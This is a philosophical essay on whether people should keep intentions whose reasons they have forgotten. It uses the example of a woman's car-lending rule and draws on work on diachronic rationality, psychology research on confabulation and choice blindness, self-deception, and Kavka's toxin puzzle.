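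Bratman's best-known version of the objection concerns a person who decides against her own better judgement. She thinks her intention is ill-advised, so it would be odd for her to count having it as a reason to act on it. Smith (2015), in *One dogma of philosophy of action*, replies that such examples involve defective intentions, so they don't show that soundly formed intentions give no reasons. Loving someone can give a person reasons, and Smith argues that a soundly formed intention might too, though he claims only that the usual objection doesn't rule this out.

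Mara formed her intention soundly, so hers is the kind of case Smith leaves open. Even if having made the resolution gave her a reason to keep it, that reason might be weak, and she would have to weigh it against the neighbour's need for a car once her sister had explained that he was insured.

Someone who has forgotten her reasons for an intention does better to treat the intention as evidence that she had them. If a shopkeeper finds a note by the till saying "No credit for Mr Hale", the note suggests that somebody had a reason to refuse him credit, though it doesn't create one. Relying on the note isn't bootstrapping, in which an intention supplies its own justification, because the note no longer supports refusing credit if it turns out to be mistaken or out of date.

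In *The Subjective Authority of Intention*, O'Brien thinks that people don't need to trust their earlier selves' reasons to feel bound by their intentions. Someone who has decided, against her better judgement, to go to the pub at lunchtime may still feel that she must stop at a cash machine on the way, though she doesn't think she was trustworthy when she made the plan. O'Brien is explaining why intentions feel binding, so the example doesn't count against using intentions as evidence. But it does mean that Mara shouldn't trust the feeling, since she might feel just as strongly that she must refuse if she had made the rule in a fit of temper.

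### Keeping a conclusion without its grounds

People keep beliefs after forgetting the evidence for them, and the American philosopher Gilbert Harman defends this in *Change in View* (1986). As Feldman (1989) explains in a review, Harman rejects the theory that people should keep track of their original justifications and give up any belief that has lost its justification. People generally can't remember their justifications, and if they tried to, they would clutter their minds with information they don't need. The theory would also require them to abandon most of what they believe. Harman concludes that a person should give up a belief only when she positively believes that her reasons for it are no good. (Some computer programs do store the justification for everything they conclude.)

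Feldman thinks this permits too much. He couldn't recall how he had learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew he was generally right about prominent politicians and that nobody had recently corrected him. This gave him a new justification to replace the one he had lost. But if he believed it would be sunny for a picnic next Sunday, and had neither a forecast nor a good record with such beliefs, the belief would be unjustified, even if he had never concluded that his reasons were bad.

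If we extend Harman's rule to intentions, Mara may go on refusing until she believes that her reasons are no good. By Feldman's standard, she needs something in favour of her rule now, such as a history of making household rules that turned out to be sensible. Feldman's standard is better for forgotten reasons, because someone who has forgotten her reason will rarely come to believe that it is bad, and so Harman's rule could let her carry on for life. Even a good record has to be kept up to date. For example, Cuomo left office at the end of 1994, and Feldman could rely on his general knowledge of governors only if he kept following the news.

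Harman's point about clutter also concerns keeping every justification. But Mara could have remembered one short reason, "No insurance for other drivers," without much effort.

### Forgotten good and bad evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman argues that whether a belief is justified still depends on its source after the person has forgotten that source. *Successfully remembering a belief and the problem of forgotten evidence* (Sakuragi, 2024) quotes two versions of his example. In the first, Sally reads in the science section of the *New York Times* that broccoli is good for her. A year later she still believes it but has forgotten where she learned it. Goldman thinks her belief is justified and, if true, is knowledge. In the second, she got the idea from the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid, and Goldman says her belief was never justified and still isn't. Michael Huemer makes the same point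 about someone who adopts a belief by wishful thinking and the next day seems to remember it as a fact. He finds it hard to see why a day's delay and some forgetfulness should make the belief justified.

These cases are a problem for philosophers who think that justification depends only on a person's present state, because the two Sallys now seem alike. Conee and Feldman suggest that seeming to remember something gives some justification for believing it, but then both Sallys have that justification. Sakuragi replies that the two are less alike than they seem. Keeping a belief usually takes many connected dispositions, and a person who lost every ground for a belief would normally lose the belief too. Someone who learned something from good evidence therefore tends to keep dispositions that still support it.

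Mara, too, could have had either of two histories. She could have made her rule after her insurer confirmed that the policy covered only her, or after taking the word of a man in a pub. Goldman's reasoning suggests that her intention is well-founded only in the first case, and an observer who knew both histories could fairly say so. But in either case Mara knows only that she doesn't lend her car, so she can't use this verdict to decide what to tell the neighbour. She needs signs of a well-founded intention that she can recognise without remembering how she formed it.

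Sakuragi's reply is less convincing for intentions. A belief may have little to sustain it without supporting knowledge, but Mara's intention can persist because she keeps acting on it.

Intentions are also more likely than beliefs to go out of date, because they depend on what the agent's circumstances will be when she acts. Mara's reason, for example, depended on a contract that her insurer could change at any renewal. Sally's belief doesn't have this problem, since if broccoli was healthy when she read about it, it is healthy now. Some beliefs do go out of date, though, as the one about Cuomo did.

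People also have to choose between equally good options, but they shouldn't believe something just because they need an answer. A person who can't remember why she chose the left-hand road may never have had a reason to prefer it. People also make plans that depend on their earlier intentions. If Mara sold her bicycle because she could count on the car being in the drive, she now has a reason to keep the car there that she didn't have when she made her rule.

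### Must a person keep an intention?

Philosophers disagree about whether rationality permits Mara to carry on, and also about whether it ever requires a person to keep an intention.

Bratman holds that it is always irrational to drop an intention while still confidently thinking that one's grounds adequately support it, even if the alternative is equally good. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and fighting with the Free French, and who can't rank the two. Suppose he decides to stay and later switches. At each moment he acts on something he values, but Bratman thinks that by switching he governs his own life over time less fully than he could have. A person who sticks to a plan is in some ways like a group of people acting together, because what she intends at one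 time meshes with what she intends at another.

Another defence of the strong requirement appeals to the commitment a person makes when she decides between options she can't compare. Her reasons don't determine which to choose, so she has to commit herself to one, and she goes back on that commitment if she then drops the intention for no reason.

Broome proposes a weaker requirement, that a person who intends to do something must either keep intending it or reconsider whether to do it, unless something cancels the intention, such as learning that the action is impossible. Sarah Paul, whom O'Brien cites, connects the authority of intentions with self-trust. Someone who keeps abandoning her plans without cause may lose confidence that she will carry out the next one.

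In *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, Ferrero (2012) describes a stored intention as a summary of past reasoning that a person can rely on without access to that reasoning. On his view, if she has little time or capacity for deliberation, and takes the intention to be correctly remembered and still warranted, she should keep it, though she may swap it for another she considers equally well supported. She judges whether it is still warranted by asking whether she is better placed to decide now than she was then. Going back over her reasons would defeat the purpose of a summary. Ferrero thinks the same requirement applies to stored beliefs.

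Tenenbaum, in *Minimalism about Intention*, denies that there is any such requirement. A driver decides to go left at a fork where the roads are equally good. When he gets there he turns right, either because he has forgotten or for no reason. The right-hand road serves him just as well, so it is hard to say what he did wrong.

In a more difficult example, Larry can't rank being a professional footballer against being a stay-at-home father. He decides on football, spends $200 on a ball and net, and changes his mind the next day. Tenenbaum thinks either choice is still permissible, even though switching looks foolish, because a $200 difference in cost wouldn't make either life better than the other. Larry would ruin himself if he switched every day, but that only means he mustn't switch too often, just as the danger of accepting every drink at a party only means that a guest shouldn't accept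 too many.

Tenenbaum seems right about a single change of mind. A person can value governing her life over time and still occasionally switch between options when neither is better. But this helps Mara less than it helps Larry. He knows that neither of his options is better, whereas she doesn't know how lending compares with refusing, because she has forgotten the consideration that decided it. If she drops her rule on a whim, she may be giving up something valuable.

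Mara also doesn't need a persistence requirement to defend carrying on. Tenenbaum himself says that whatever justified forming an intention is normally preserved along with it, so a person who keeps the intention is justified in acting on it. But Mara could fully satisfy Ferrero's requirement even though her rationale has lapsed. She sees no sign that she is better placed to decide than she used to be, so she takes her rule to be warranted and keeps it. Her attitudes are consistent with one another, but she is wrong about the rule, because a letter that would have changed her original decision is lying in a drawer.

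Altner (2021), in *A counterfactual account of diachronic structural rationality*, comes closer to the right verdict. He proposes that a person should reconsider in light of new information if and only if that information would have made a difference when she first deliberated. News that her policy covered any driver would have made a difference to Mara, so she should reconsider. But she can't apply the test, because she no longer knows what she was weighing.

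### Is forgetting a fault?

Broome describes his requirement as "just the requirement not to forget an intention". *Diachronic Requirements on Practical Commitments* (del Corral, 2015) objects that forgetting is something that happens to a person. If you plan to watch the last episode of *Breaking Bad* tonight, then slip on the way to work, hit your head and forget the plan, you haven't been irrational. At most, rationality might require you to take precautions, such as setting an alarm or asking a friend to remind you.

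Tenenbaum agrees, and points out that people do well to forget old phone numbers. He also imagines a driver who will face 50 forks where both roads are equally good. Making many decisions at the wheel tires the driver, so he makes them all beforehand, expecting to remember about 40. If forgetting were irrational, expecting to forget the other ten would give him some reason not to plan ahead, which is hard to believe.

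These arguments concern people who forget what they intended. Mara still does what she decided and has forgotten only why, so she has at least as good an excuse. But Del Corral's point about precautions applies to her. She based a rule that could last for decades on a contract that would soon come up for renewal, and she could have written the reason on the policy.

Del Corral and Broome also disagree about what happens if a person starts to reconsider an intention without reaching a decision. Broome holds that once she has begun to consider whether to do something, she may permanently drop her intention to do it. Del Corral thinks she has only suspended it. On Del Corral's view, someone who is wondering whether to tidy his desk when the phone rings, and never returns to the question, still intends to tidy it.

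People who have forgotten their reasons will often be in this position, because they may search their memories and find nothing. On del Corral's view, Mara's rule then stands until she decides against it. This protects her from dropping a good rule just because she can't explain it, but it also keeps a useless rule in force if the reason for it no longer holds.

### Trusting an earlier self

A person who acts on a forgotten rationale trusts her earlier self's judgement. In *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, Hinchman asks how following through can be rational from her present point of view when she would abandon the intention if she reconsidered. He objects that Holton's practical answer leaves out important parts of the relation between her earlier and later selves. Hinchman models this relation on children's trust in their caregivers. He compares forming an intention to telling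 a story in which the self who will act is a character and a still later self is the audience. She expects the story to carry her along when the time comes to act. If she actually deliberates again and changes her mind, the earlier decision loses its authority.

This suits a dieter who turns down dessert because she still knows where her plan is leading. Mara has forgotten most of her story, so she knows what she planned to do next but not what she was trying to avoid.

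Bratman's account of temptation also requires a person to expect that, when the plan is over, she would regret having given in and would not regret having held firm. Bratman uses this condition to distinguish temptation from Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending at midnight to drink an unpleasant but otherwise harmless toxin the next day. The money arrives before the time for drinking, so anyone who then drank the toxin would expect to regret it. The dieter can predict how she will feel about the dessert, but Mara can't say whether she would regret lending the car, because that depends on what her rule was protecting her from.

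She can still trust herself as she would a reliable person who gives advice without explaining it. But the advice may be old. A pharmacist's warning about two medicines is probably still good after ten years, while a friend's tip about the last bus home probably isn't.

### How long to leave a decision alone

An example with invented numbers, which comes from none of these philosophers, shows how the age of a decision matters. Suppose a rationale has a 3 per cent chance of lapsing each year. Reconsidering the intention costs 1, and continuing to follow it after the rationale has lapsed costs 20. The probability that the rationale still holds after n years is 0.97ⁿ, so

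expected cost of carrying on = 20 × (1 − 0.97ⁿ)

This comes to 0.60 after one year and 1.18 after two. A person who remembers her rationale can check it at a cost of 1, so she should reconsider from year 2.

Now suppose she has forgotten it. When she reconsiders, she sees what she would gain by dropping the intention and not what she would lose. Say this creates a 25 per cent chance that she will wrongly drop an intention that is still sound, which also costs 20. Then

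expected cost of reconsidering = 1 + 0.25 × 20 × 0.97ⁿ = 1 + 5 × 0.97ⁿ

Reconsidering is the cheaper option once 0.97ⁿ falls below 0.76. It just misses this in year 9, so it pays only from year 10.

| Years since the decision | Carrying on | Reconsidering, rationale remembered | Reconsidering, rationale forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1 | 5.85 |
| 2 | 1.18 | 1 | 5.70 |
| 5 | 2.83 | 1 | 5.29 |
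| 8 | 4.33 | 1 | 4.92 |
| 10 | 5.25 | 1 | 4.69 |

The calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year, that she has had no relevant news, and that she must either reconsider now or carry on for good. It also assumes that reconsidering always reveals a lapse, that dropping a lapsed intention involves no loss, and that each loss of 20 covers all the later effects of the mistake. If a person who had forgotten her rationale detected only three lapses in four, reconsidering would be worthwhile from year 12 instead of year 10. The yearly risk matters more. At 1 per cent, reconsidering would be worthwhile from year 6 with a remembered rationale and from year 28 with a forgotten one.

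Forgetting can therefore justify leaving an intention alone for longer, because a person who doesn't know what it is for is likely to judge it badly. But forgetting still leaves her worse off. In year 10 her expected loss is 4.69 even if she chooses well, whereas someone who remembered the reason could settle the matter with a loss of 1. A note of the reason would have reduced her expected loss by 3.69 by then, so long-lasting rules with short reasons are worth annotating, even if the notes add a little clutter.

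Mara also needs a prompt to reconsider that takes little effort to notice. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, points out that if deciding whether to reconsider took as much computation as deliberating, an agent might as well deliberate every time. He proposes that an agent should reconsider when an option that conflicts with its plans is valuable enough in a respect that the agent can assess with almost no computation. This prompt works even for someone who has forgotten her reasons. If the neighbour needs the car to take his child to hospital, Mara doesn't need to remember anything about insurance to see that she should think again.

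### When a forgotten rationale deserves trust

Trusting a forgotten rationale is most reasonable when the relevant facts change slowly and wrongly dropping the intention would be worse than wrongly keeping it. The rule against mixing two cleaning products meets both conditions, because the chemistry stays the same and keeping the products apart is easy. Trust is also more reasonable if the person knows that she decided calmly and with good information, even if she has forgotten the information itself.

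She can relax further if she would notice the rule becoming unnecessary. A man might start leaving for work at seven because of roadworks, then forget why. Once the roadworks end, he will arrive early, which gives him a reason to reconsider when he leaves.

Mara's rule does poorly by most of these standards. Insurance policies change, and refusing won't help her find out whether hers has. But she made the rule after an expensive lesson, and she can't investigate much while the neighbour waits on the doorstep, so she can reasonably refuse him this afternoon.

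But she could ring her sister this evening, ask why she stopped lending the car, and then read the policy. That would remind her of the reason and remove most of the risk of dropping a sound rule by mistake. If the effort of calling and reading counts as about 1, it has been worth making since year 2. Now that the neighbour has asked her why and she couldn't answer, she has little excuse not to call.

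## How well do people know why they are doing what they do?

When the neighbour asked Mara why she wouldn't lend him her car, she admitted she didn't know. Many people would have given a reason and believed it. People usually know what they are doing and what they intend to do next. They are less reliable about their reasons, especially after some time has passed, and they often don't notice when they are wrong.

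### Answers to "Why?"

Anscombe holds that an action is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it. The question doesn't apply if the person was unaware of what she was doing, or knew of it only by observing it. For example, a man who learns from the sound that his foot is tapping can only answer, "I didn't realise I was doing that." Mara knows that she is refusing without having to listen to herself, so neither exception applies to her.

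People can know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves, which Anscombe calls knowledge without observation. According to Pacherie's *Conscious Intentions*, David Velleman's explanation is that intentions reliably cause the actions they are about, so a person can normally tell what she is doing from what she intends. She can be wrong, as when she writes a line without looking and the pen has run dry.

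Anscombe says the question "Why?" still applies to an action when the answer is "for no particular reason", just as the question of how much money someone has in his pocket still applies when the answer is "none". A woman doodling during a phone call can say that she has no reason to doodle and still be doing it intentionally.

"I had a reason, but I've forgotten it" seems to be a third kind of answer. Unlike the man tapping his foot, Mara accepts the question, and unlike the doodler, she claims to have had a reason. If she has no reason, the neighbour can fairly press her to change her mind, but if she has forgotten one, he would do better to help her find out what it was.

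Her answer is also easier to get wrong than the doodler's. She knows without observation that she is refusing, but whether she once had a reason is a question about her past. She may remember having had one, or she may only infer that she did because she doesn't think of herself as someone who makes rules without a reason.

Pacherie contrasts Anscombe's interest in self-knowledge with Bratman's interest in planning. Mara can still plan around her intention, since she can count on the car being in the drive. But her intention gives her only part of the self-understanding that Anscombe describes, because she can say what she is doing but not why.

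### Knowing what one intends

Mara at least knows that she intends not to lend the car. The philosopher Sarah Paul has tried to explain how people know what they intend, starting from an account by Richard Moran. Moran points out that someone who wants to know whether she believes it is raining considers whether it is raining, rather than searching her mind. He suggests that people can learn what they intend in a similar way, by considering what they have reason to do.

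Paul replies that this often gives no answer, or the wrong one. A shopper facing twenty identical cans of soup has no reason to prefer any of them, yet she knows which one she means to take. A smoker can think he ought to quit while knowing he intends to keep smoking.

According to Paul, people know what they intend to do because they have decided to do it. Decisions are conscious and normally produce intentions, so someone who has just decided to do something can assume she intends to do it. Later she can rely on her memory of deciding, or on keeping track of her plans and policies. Mara knows her rule by keeping track of it.

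People can be wrong about what they intend. Paul imagines a woman, Anna, who decides to end an affair, although her passion for her lover is so strong that she could never bring herself even to try. Anna believes she intends to leave him. Paul thinks she is mistaken, and that she intends to continue the affair without knowing it.

Peter Carruthers, who is more sceptical, argues that people never acquire an intention consciously, even when they tell themselves in inner speech what they intend, and that they know their own intentions by observation, as Vierkant reports in *How Do You Know That You Settled a Question?*. If he is right, Mara knows about her rule in much the same way as her neighbour does, though she has had more to observe. But Carruthers and Paul are both explaining how people know what they intend, and someone can know what she intends without knowing why.

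Paul describes someone who recalls that he intends to build a squirrel house. He can see good reasons to build it and good reasons not to bother, but he can't think why he settled on building it. According to Paul, he may reasonably trust the decision and carry on if he remembers making it, but otherwise he should reopen the question and decide again.

A person who decides again learns what she intends from now on. She doesn't learn what she intended before, as Paul acknowledges, and she learns even less about her old reasons. Suppose Mara decides again, on the doorstep, to keep the car at home because its clutch is unreliable. She now knows what she intends and can say why, but she has learned nothing about why she started refusing.

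### Reasons that change in memory

In 2002 the French composer Jacques Loussier sued the rapper Eminem, claiming that the song "Kill You" sampled his music and had helped sell its album. Eminem's team surveyed people who had bought the album, and only 1 per cent said they had bought it for that song. According to Jarrett's *How reliable is our memory for our own previous intentions* (2011), nobody knew whether to trust such answers. Suzanne Kaasa, Elizabeth Loftus and a colleague tested them in *Remembering why* (2011).

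For *Misremembering Motives* (2020), Murphy, Loftus and colleagues asked nearly 600 students why they had bought, downloaded or copied their most recent album, which most had acquired within the previous two weeks. Six months to a year later, the researchers asked them again. Only 21 per cent gave entirely consistent reasons. Another 30 per cent left out reasons they had given before, and 49 per cent gave new ones. When 82 of the students answered a third time, their reasons had changed much less since the second round. Jarrett notes that a lawyer who heard only the later answers might mistake that consistency for accuracy.

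People may not think hard about buying an album, so Murphy and colleagues studied a more serious decision, how to vote in Ireland's 2018 referendum on abortion. They asked 601 people for their reasons one week, three months, six months and twelve months after the vote. Two researchers sorted the answers into 30 categories, such as bodily autonomy or the value of human life. Only 11 per cent gave the same set of reasons every time, but 83 per cent repeated at least one of their original reasons in every later survey. Only 4 per cent never repeated any.

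A person who leaves out a reason may just not feel like typing it. To check this, Murphy and colleagues ended the last survey with a list of possible reasons and asked participants to tick all that applied. Participants didn't tick 17 per cent of the reasons they had written down a year earlier. Of the 36 people who had originally said they were voting against the influence of the Church, 23 didn't tick that reason.

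The list also prompted people to claim reasons they hadn't mentioned. Only 8 per cent of Yes voters cited compassion in their own words, but moments later 90 per cent ticked it on the list. They may have had this reason all along and thought it too obvious to write down, or they may have ticked it because it seemed like the sort of reason they would have had.

These studies measure whether people's answers agree with one another, so they can't show whether even the first answer was right. Participants in the Irish study already knew the result when they first gave their reasons. Sometimes, though, the timing of events shows that a stated reason is wrong. Murphy and colleagues mention a man who told a newspaper that he had voted for Britain to leave the European Union because of a terrorist attack in Manchester, which happened almost a year after the vote.

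Choosing an album or casting a vote is also a one-time act, so people have little need to remember their reasons. Mara, however, acts on her decision again whenever someone asks for the car. Having to explain each refusal might help her remember her reason, but it would also give her repeated chances to replace it.

### Explaining a choice one never made

Researchers can be more confident that someone's explanation for a choice is wrong if they control what caused the choice. Psychologists call it confabulation when someone gives a false explanation that she sincerely believes (for a review, see Gantman, Adriaanse and colleagues, 2017). In a 1977 study, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose the best of several identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. People chose the rightmost pair most often. Nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason, and people denied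 that it had made a difference when the researchers suggested it.

*Verbal Reports and "Real" Reasons* argues that psychologists confuse people's reasons for acting with other influences on them. A shopper might choose the last pair of stockings because it seems softer, and it might seem softer because she felt it last. She would then be right about her reason and unaware only of why the pair seemed softer. This is a fair objection to the stockings study, because the study shows that people overlook some causes of their choices but doesn't show that they are wrong about what they considered.

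The objection is weaker against choice blindness, which Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported in 2005. They showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials the researchers secretly switched the pictures, handed people the face they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13 per cent of the switches. When they didn't notice, they explained a choice they hadn't made, and their explanations were as detailed, specific and emotional as those they gave for real choices. Later studies found the same effect with political and moral attitudes.

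A reason such as "I like her smile" may fit both faces, so some of these explanations could be true of the original choice by luck. But the ease with which people gave them shows that a fluent, detailed explanation is poor evidence that someone remembers her reason. (An AI system's account of a goal that it acquired in training needs an independent check too.)

### Acting on a goal one doesn't know about

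In a familiar demonstration of post-hypnotic suggestion, a hypnotist tells someone to walk round the room after waking and to forget the instruction. The person later walks round the room and, if asked why, says he was feeling fidgety. This anecdote proves little, since he might be playing along. A neurological case is harder to dismiss. *Making sense of one's actions in an explanatory vacuum* (Parks-Stamm, Oettingen and Gollwitzer, 2010) describes a patient whose brain hemispheres could no longer communicate. Researchers showed the command "walk" only to the right hemisphere, which couldn't speak. The patient stood up and, when asked why, gave an explanation such as "I wanted a soda."

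To study ordinary people, psychologists have used priming, which means showing people words or pictures meant to activate a goal without their knowing it. In *Nonconscious goal pursuit*, Oettingen, Grant and colleagues (2006) studied how acting on such a goal feels. They had 79 students write stories about pictures, each supposedly working with a partner in another room. They told some students to be assertive and some to be accommodating, and gave some no instruction. The others saw combative words (such as "resist"), accommodating words (such as "comply") or neutral words flash on a screen for 60 milliseconds, too briefly to read. Everyone then commented on the partner's story and rated nine negative feelings, for a possible total of 9 to 63.

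Students primed with combative words averaged 30.3 on negative feelings, while those openly told to be assertive averaged 14.4. Among students with an accommodating goal, the averages were almost the same whether the goal was conscious (21.7) or primed (22.3). Oettingen and colleagues concluded that people feel bad when they break a social norm, here cooperation, and can't explain why they did. They called this an "explanatory vacuum". A student who had been told to be assertive could explain her rudeness by pointing to the instruction.

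The result is weaker than the 16-point gap suggests. Each group had only about 13 students, and those told to be assertive had the lowest average of all six groups. Students primed with neutral words scored 23.8, only 6.5 points below those primed with combative ones. The combative words also had little effect on behaviour, and the effect was only marginally significant on a one-sided test, so the students may have had little rudeness to explain.

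Parks-Stamm and colleagues tested whether a ready-made explanation would remove the bad feeling. They primed students to compete in a cooperative game, where competing meant working fast. Some had just done an unrelated task as quickly as they could, and others as accurately as they could. Gantman and colleagues report that the students who had worked quickly felt better afterwards, presumably because they thought they were still in a hurry. The researchers inferred this explanation from the absence of bad feeling.

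Marieke Adriaanse and colleagues primed dieters with words about pleasure and then gave them chocolate to taste. Dieters with strict standards tended to blame an earlier word task for tiring them out and making them crave sugar. When the researchers told some dieters in a later experiment that the words might have affected how much they ate, those dieters didn't use this excuse, which suggests that people are less likely to invent a reason if they have the true one.

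Goal priming has a mixed replication record, so these results need caution. Gantman and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that several classic priming experiments had failed when other laboratories repeated them. They cite a meta-analysis that found an average effect of 0.35 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen primed person would show more of the behaviour than an unprimed one about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if priming did nothing. The true effect could be smaller if researchers left failed studies unpublished. Gantman and colleagues call for larger replications of the work on explanatory vacuums.

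Choice blindness and the split-brain patient support the claim that people invent reasons, even without the priming studies. The priming studies suggest that people do this unprompted when their behaviour is unexpected or breaks a norm. They also do it when someone asks. Someone who walks into a room and can't think why she came will usually just say so, since little is at stake. Mara is under more pressure to give a reason, because turning down a neighbour looks unfriendly and he is standing there waiting for an explanation.

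### Admitting ignorance, inventing a reason, adopting a new one

Mara could tell her neighbour that she doesn't know why she refuses. That would be awkward, but they would both know that her reason is missing, and Mara might ask her sister.

Or she could sincerely blame the unreliable clutch, though it has never influenced her. If a garage then repaired it, she would still refuse and probably find something else to blame, because her refusal doesn't depend on the reason she invented.

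But a reason someone invents to explain an intention can later become the reason they keep it. Suppose she repeats the story about the clutch to other people who ask to borrow the car, begins to listen for odd noises, and comes to worry about what a careless driver would do to it. By winter the clutch really is why she refuses, and she would lend the car if a garage repaired it.

Some evidence supports the first steps of this process. In one experiment in Bar-Anan, Wilson and Hassin's *Inaccurate self-knowledge formation as a result of automatic behavior*, people primed with the idea of money tended to choose a game illustrated with presidents as they appear on banknotes. They learned whether the game was difficult or easy only after choosing it. Gantman and colleagues report that people who heard it was difficult said they liked difficult games more, and asked for more information on how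 to pursue challenges. A feature they hadn't known about when they chose had become part of how they saw themselves and had begun to guide what they did next. As of 2017, no other laboratory had reproduced these experiments, and nobody had tracked such a reason over weeks or months, so we don't know how often people end up like Mara in winter.

Someone who has adopted a new reason has no cue that she has lost the old one. Mara can say at once, and truthfully, why she refuses. She will probably give the same answer if asked why she started refusing, but that answer is false, and people rarely distinguish the two questions. An observer may be misled too. If Mara's sister tells her that the insurance now covers everyone and she still says no, her intention looks self-sustaining, but it depends on the clutch. Finding out what happened would require comparing her answer with a record from the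 time of the crash, then repairing the clutch to see whether she still refuses.

Adopting a new reason isn't a fault in itself. Allport's musician is no worse off for playing out of love instead of wounded pride, and a rule with a good current reason is better than one with a lapsed reason or none. But Mara already had her rule and found a reason to fit it, rather than choosing the rule by weighing the clutch against her neighbour's needs. She can correct for this by asking whether she would make the rule today for the sake of the clutch alone. If a quick lesson in changing gear would protect the clutch, the clutch doesn't justify turning everyone away.

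Mara would also be at fault if she gave her new reason as her original one when someone was relying on the history, as a court might. Replacing a reason can be dangerous if the forgotten one still holds. If her insurer had never changed the policy, Mara would hand her keys to an uninsured driver once the clutch was fixed, sure that the only reason for her rule had gone.

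## Is an intention still the agent's own if its origin is hidden from it?

Mara didn't mean to forget about the insurance, but some people deliberately try to acquire a conviction or an intention by a method that seems to work only if they later stop being aware of it. Philosophers disagree about whether the resulting conviction or intention is really the person's own, and their answers also bear on rules that people pick up from parents or have forced on them.

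### Acting as if one believed

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that it is prudent to believe in God, since a believer may gain an eternity of happiness and risks only something finite. In *Selections from Pascal's Pensées*, he imagines a listener who accepts this but can't bring himself to believe. Pascal tells him to stop looking for proofs and copy people who were once in his position, by taking holy water and having masses said. He says that in time this will make the listener believe and will "deaden" his "acuteness". The listener answers that this is what he is afraid of, and Pascal asks what he has to lose.

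Pascal also points out that people can't always keep their proofs in mind, and that reasoning falters when any of its principles is missing. He therefore wants the mind to see the reasons at least once in a lifetime, and habit to sustain the belief from then on. Harman later defended forgetting one's evidence on similar grounds. But Pascal's listener has seen only that believing would benefit him, so his habit would not preserve any evidence that God exists.

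Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that nobody can knowingly believe something at will. *Deciding to Believe Without Self-Deception* (Cook, 1987) sets out his argument. To believe something is to believe that it is true. If I could believe things at will, I could do so whether they were true or not, and I would know that I could. I would then have to hold a belief while knowing that I had adopted it without evidence. Williams allowed that indirect methods might work, but only through self-deception. Jon Elster, who wrote about Pascal's advice, held that a person can't both believe something and believe that her belief stems from a decision to believe it. If that is right, Pascal's convert must at some stage forget that he decided to believe.

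Cook offers a counterexample. Nick, a biology student at a small fundamentalist college, is a creationist who wants a career in biology but doesn't want to be a hypocrite. He decides to believe in evolution. He goes to Harvard because he expects that his professors' prestige and the daily need to use evolutionary assumptions will convert him. Six years later he accepts the theory, remembers the whole plan, and smiles at how ignorant he used to be. Harvard has changed what he counts as good evidence as well as what he concludes from it. The younger Nick can dismiss the older one's belief as a result of social pressure at Harvard, and the older Nick can dismiss the younger one's as a result of his upbringing.

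Elster's principle is therefore too strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes an atheist who trains herself to believe in God because belief is a good bet. She later remembers doing this and concludes that God's grace led her to the truth by a misguided path. She and Nick can both admit they decided to believe, because they now think the belief has better support than that decision.

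J. L. Mackie thought Pascal's method does violence to a person's reason. Davis, in *Pascal on Self-Caused Belief*, replies that Pascal recommends it only where reason can't settle the matter, and that a person who declines to choose goes without the belief anyway. But one step Davis suggests is never to question the religion's central claims. Davis thereby concedes a good deal to Mackie, because that habit would also keep the convert from discovering a mistake.

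People can more easily hold an intention than a belief while knowing that they chose it. It is normal to say "I intend to because I decided to," but strange to say "I believe it because I decided to." So a person usually doesn't need to hide an intention's origin from herself. She does need to if the intention depends on a belief she knows to be false, or if she would benefit from having the intention but not from acting on it.

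### Counting on a bad memory

In a 1988 example by Brian McLaughlin, a woman wants to miss an unpleasant meeting three months away. She writes a later date in her appointment book, expecting to forget the true one and trust the book. If this works, she will sincerely intend to attend on the wrong day. *Real Self-Deception* (Mele 1998) describes Ike, a forgetful prankster who has fooled friends by forging entries in their diaries. He falsely writes in his own diary that he was particularly brilliant in class that day, and he believes the entry when he reads it weeks later.

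Neither has to believe a thing and its opposite at once, because each has forgotten the truth before the deception takes effect. Mele accepts that Ike deceives himself as intentionally as he deceived his friends, but thinks such schemes are far from ordinary self-deception, such as a wife's refusal to see that her husband is having an affair.

People can also hide an origin from themselves without planning to. George Quattrone and Amos Tversky asked people to hold a forearm in cold water for as long as they could bear it. They then told some participants that greater tolerance was a sign of a healthy heart and others that lower tolerance was, and repeated the test. Participants tended to shift in the direction that suggested good health, and most denied having tried to. Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of the deniers believed, without being aware of it, that they had tried. Mele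 replies that this extra belief explains nothing, because wanting a healthy heart and thinking that a longer or shorter time would indicate one would be enough to produce the shift. He compares the participants to a student who enrols in law school because she longs for her parents' love, but who has never known this and believes at every level that she simply wants to be a lawyer.

### Forgetting the terms of the toxin offer

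In Kavka's (1983) *The Toxin Puzzle*, a billionaire offers you a million dollars to intend to drink a toxin, whether or not you later drink it. A brain scanner checks for the intention at midnight, and you are free to change your mind once the money arrives the next morning. You can't win by planning to form the intention and drop it later, because someone who plans to drop an intention doesn't have it. Gritting your teeth and muttering "I will drink that toxin" doesn't help either. The money gives you a reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink, and Kavka concludes that reasons for acting constrain what people can intend, much as evidence constrains what they can believe.

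The contract also rules out hiring a hypnotist and forgetting the main facts. Suppose it allowed forgetting, and at ten in the evening you took a drug that erased one clause from your memory, so that you thought you would be paid for drinking. At midnight you would sincerely intend to drink, and you would win. But unless the early payment made you suspicious, you would then drink the toxin and be ill for a day needlessly. To avoid this, you could give your daughter a letter to hand you at breakfast. You would still spend the night wrong about your own situation, and you would lose the intention as soon as you read the letter.

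This trick wins the money without refuting Kavka, because at midnight you would think you had a reason to drink. Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, describes another kind of forgetting that does challenge him. Tonight you arrange for the toxin to be in tomorrow's tea and for yourself to forget about it before then. At midnight you still remember the plan. You know that you will have no reason to drink the toxin, but you intend to drink it unintentionally, along with your tea. Mele infers that not every intention to do something rests on reasons for doing it. He grants that Kavka may still be right about intentions to do something intentionally.

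With the tea, you can't avoid the illness, because you have to be confident at midnight that you will drink it, and you wouldn't be if you expected a letter at breakfast. The billionaire might also complain that he didn't offer to pay for this kind of intention.

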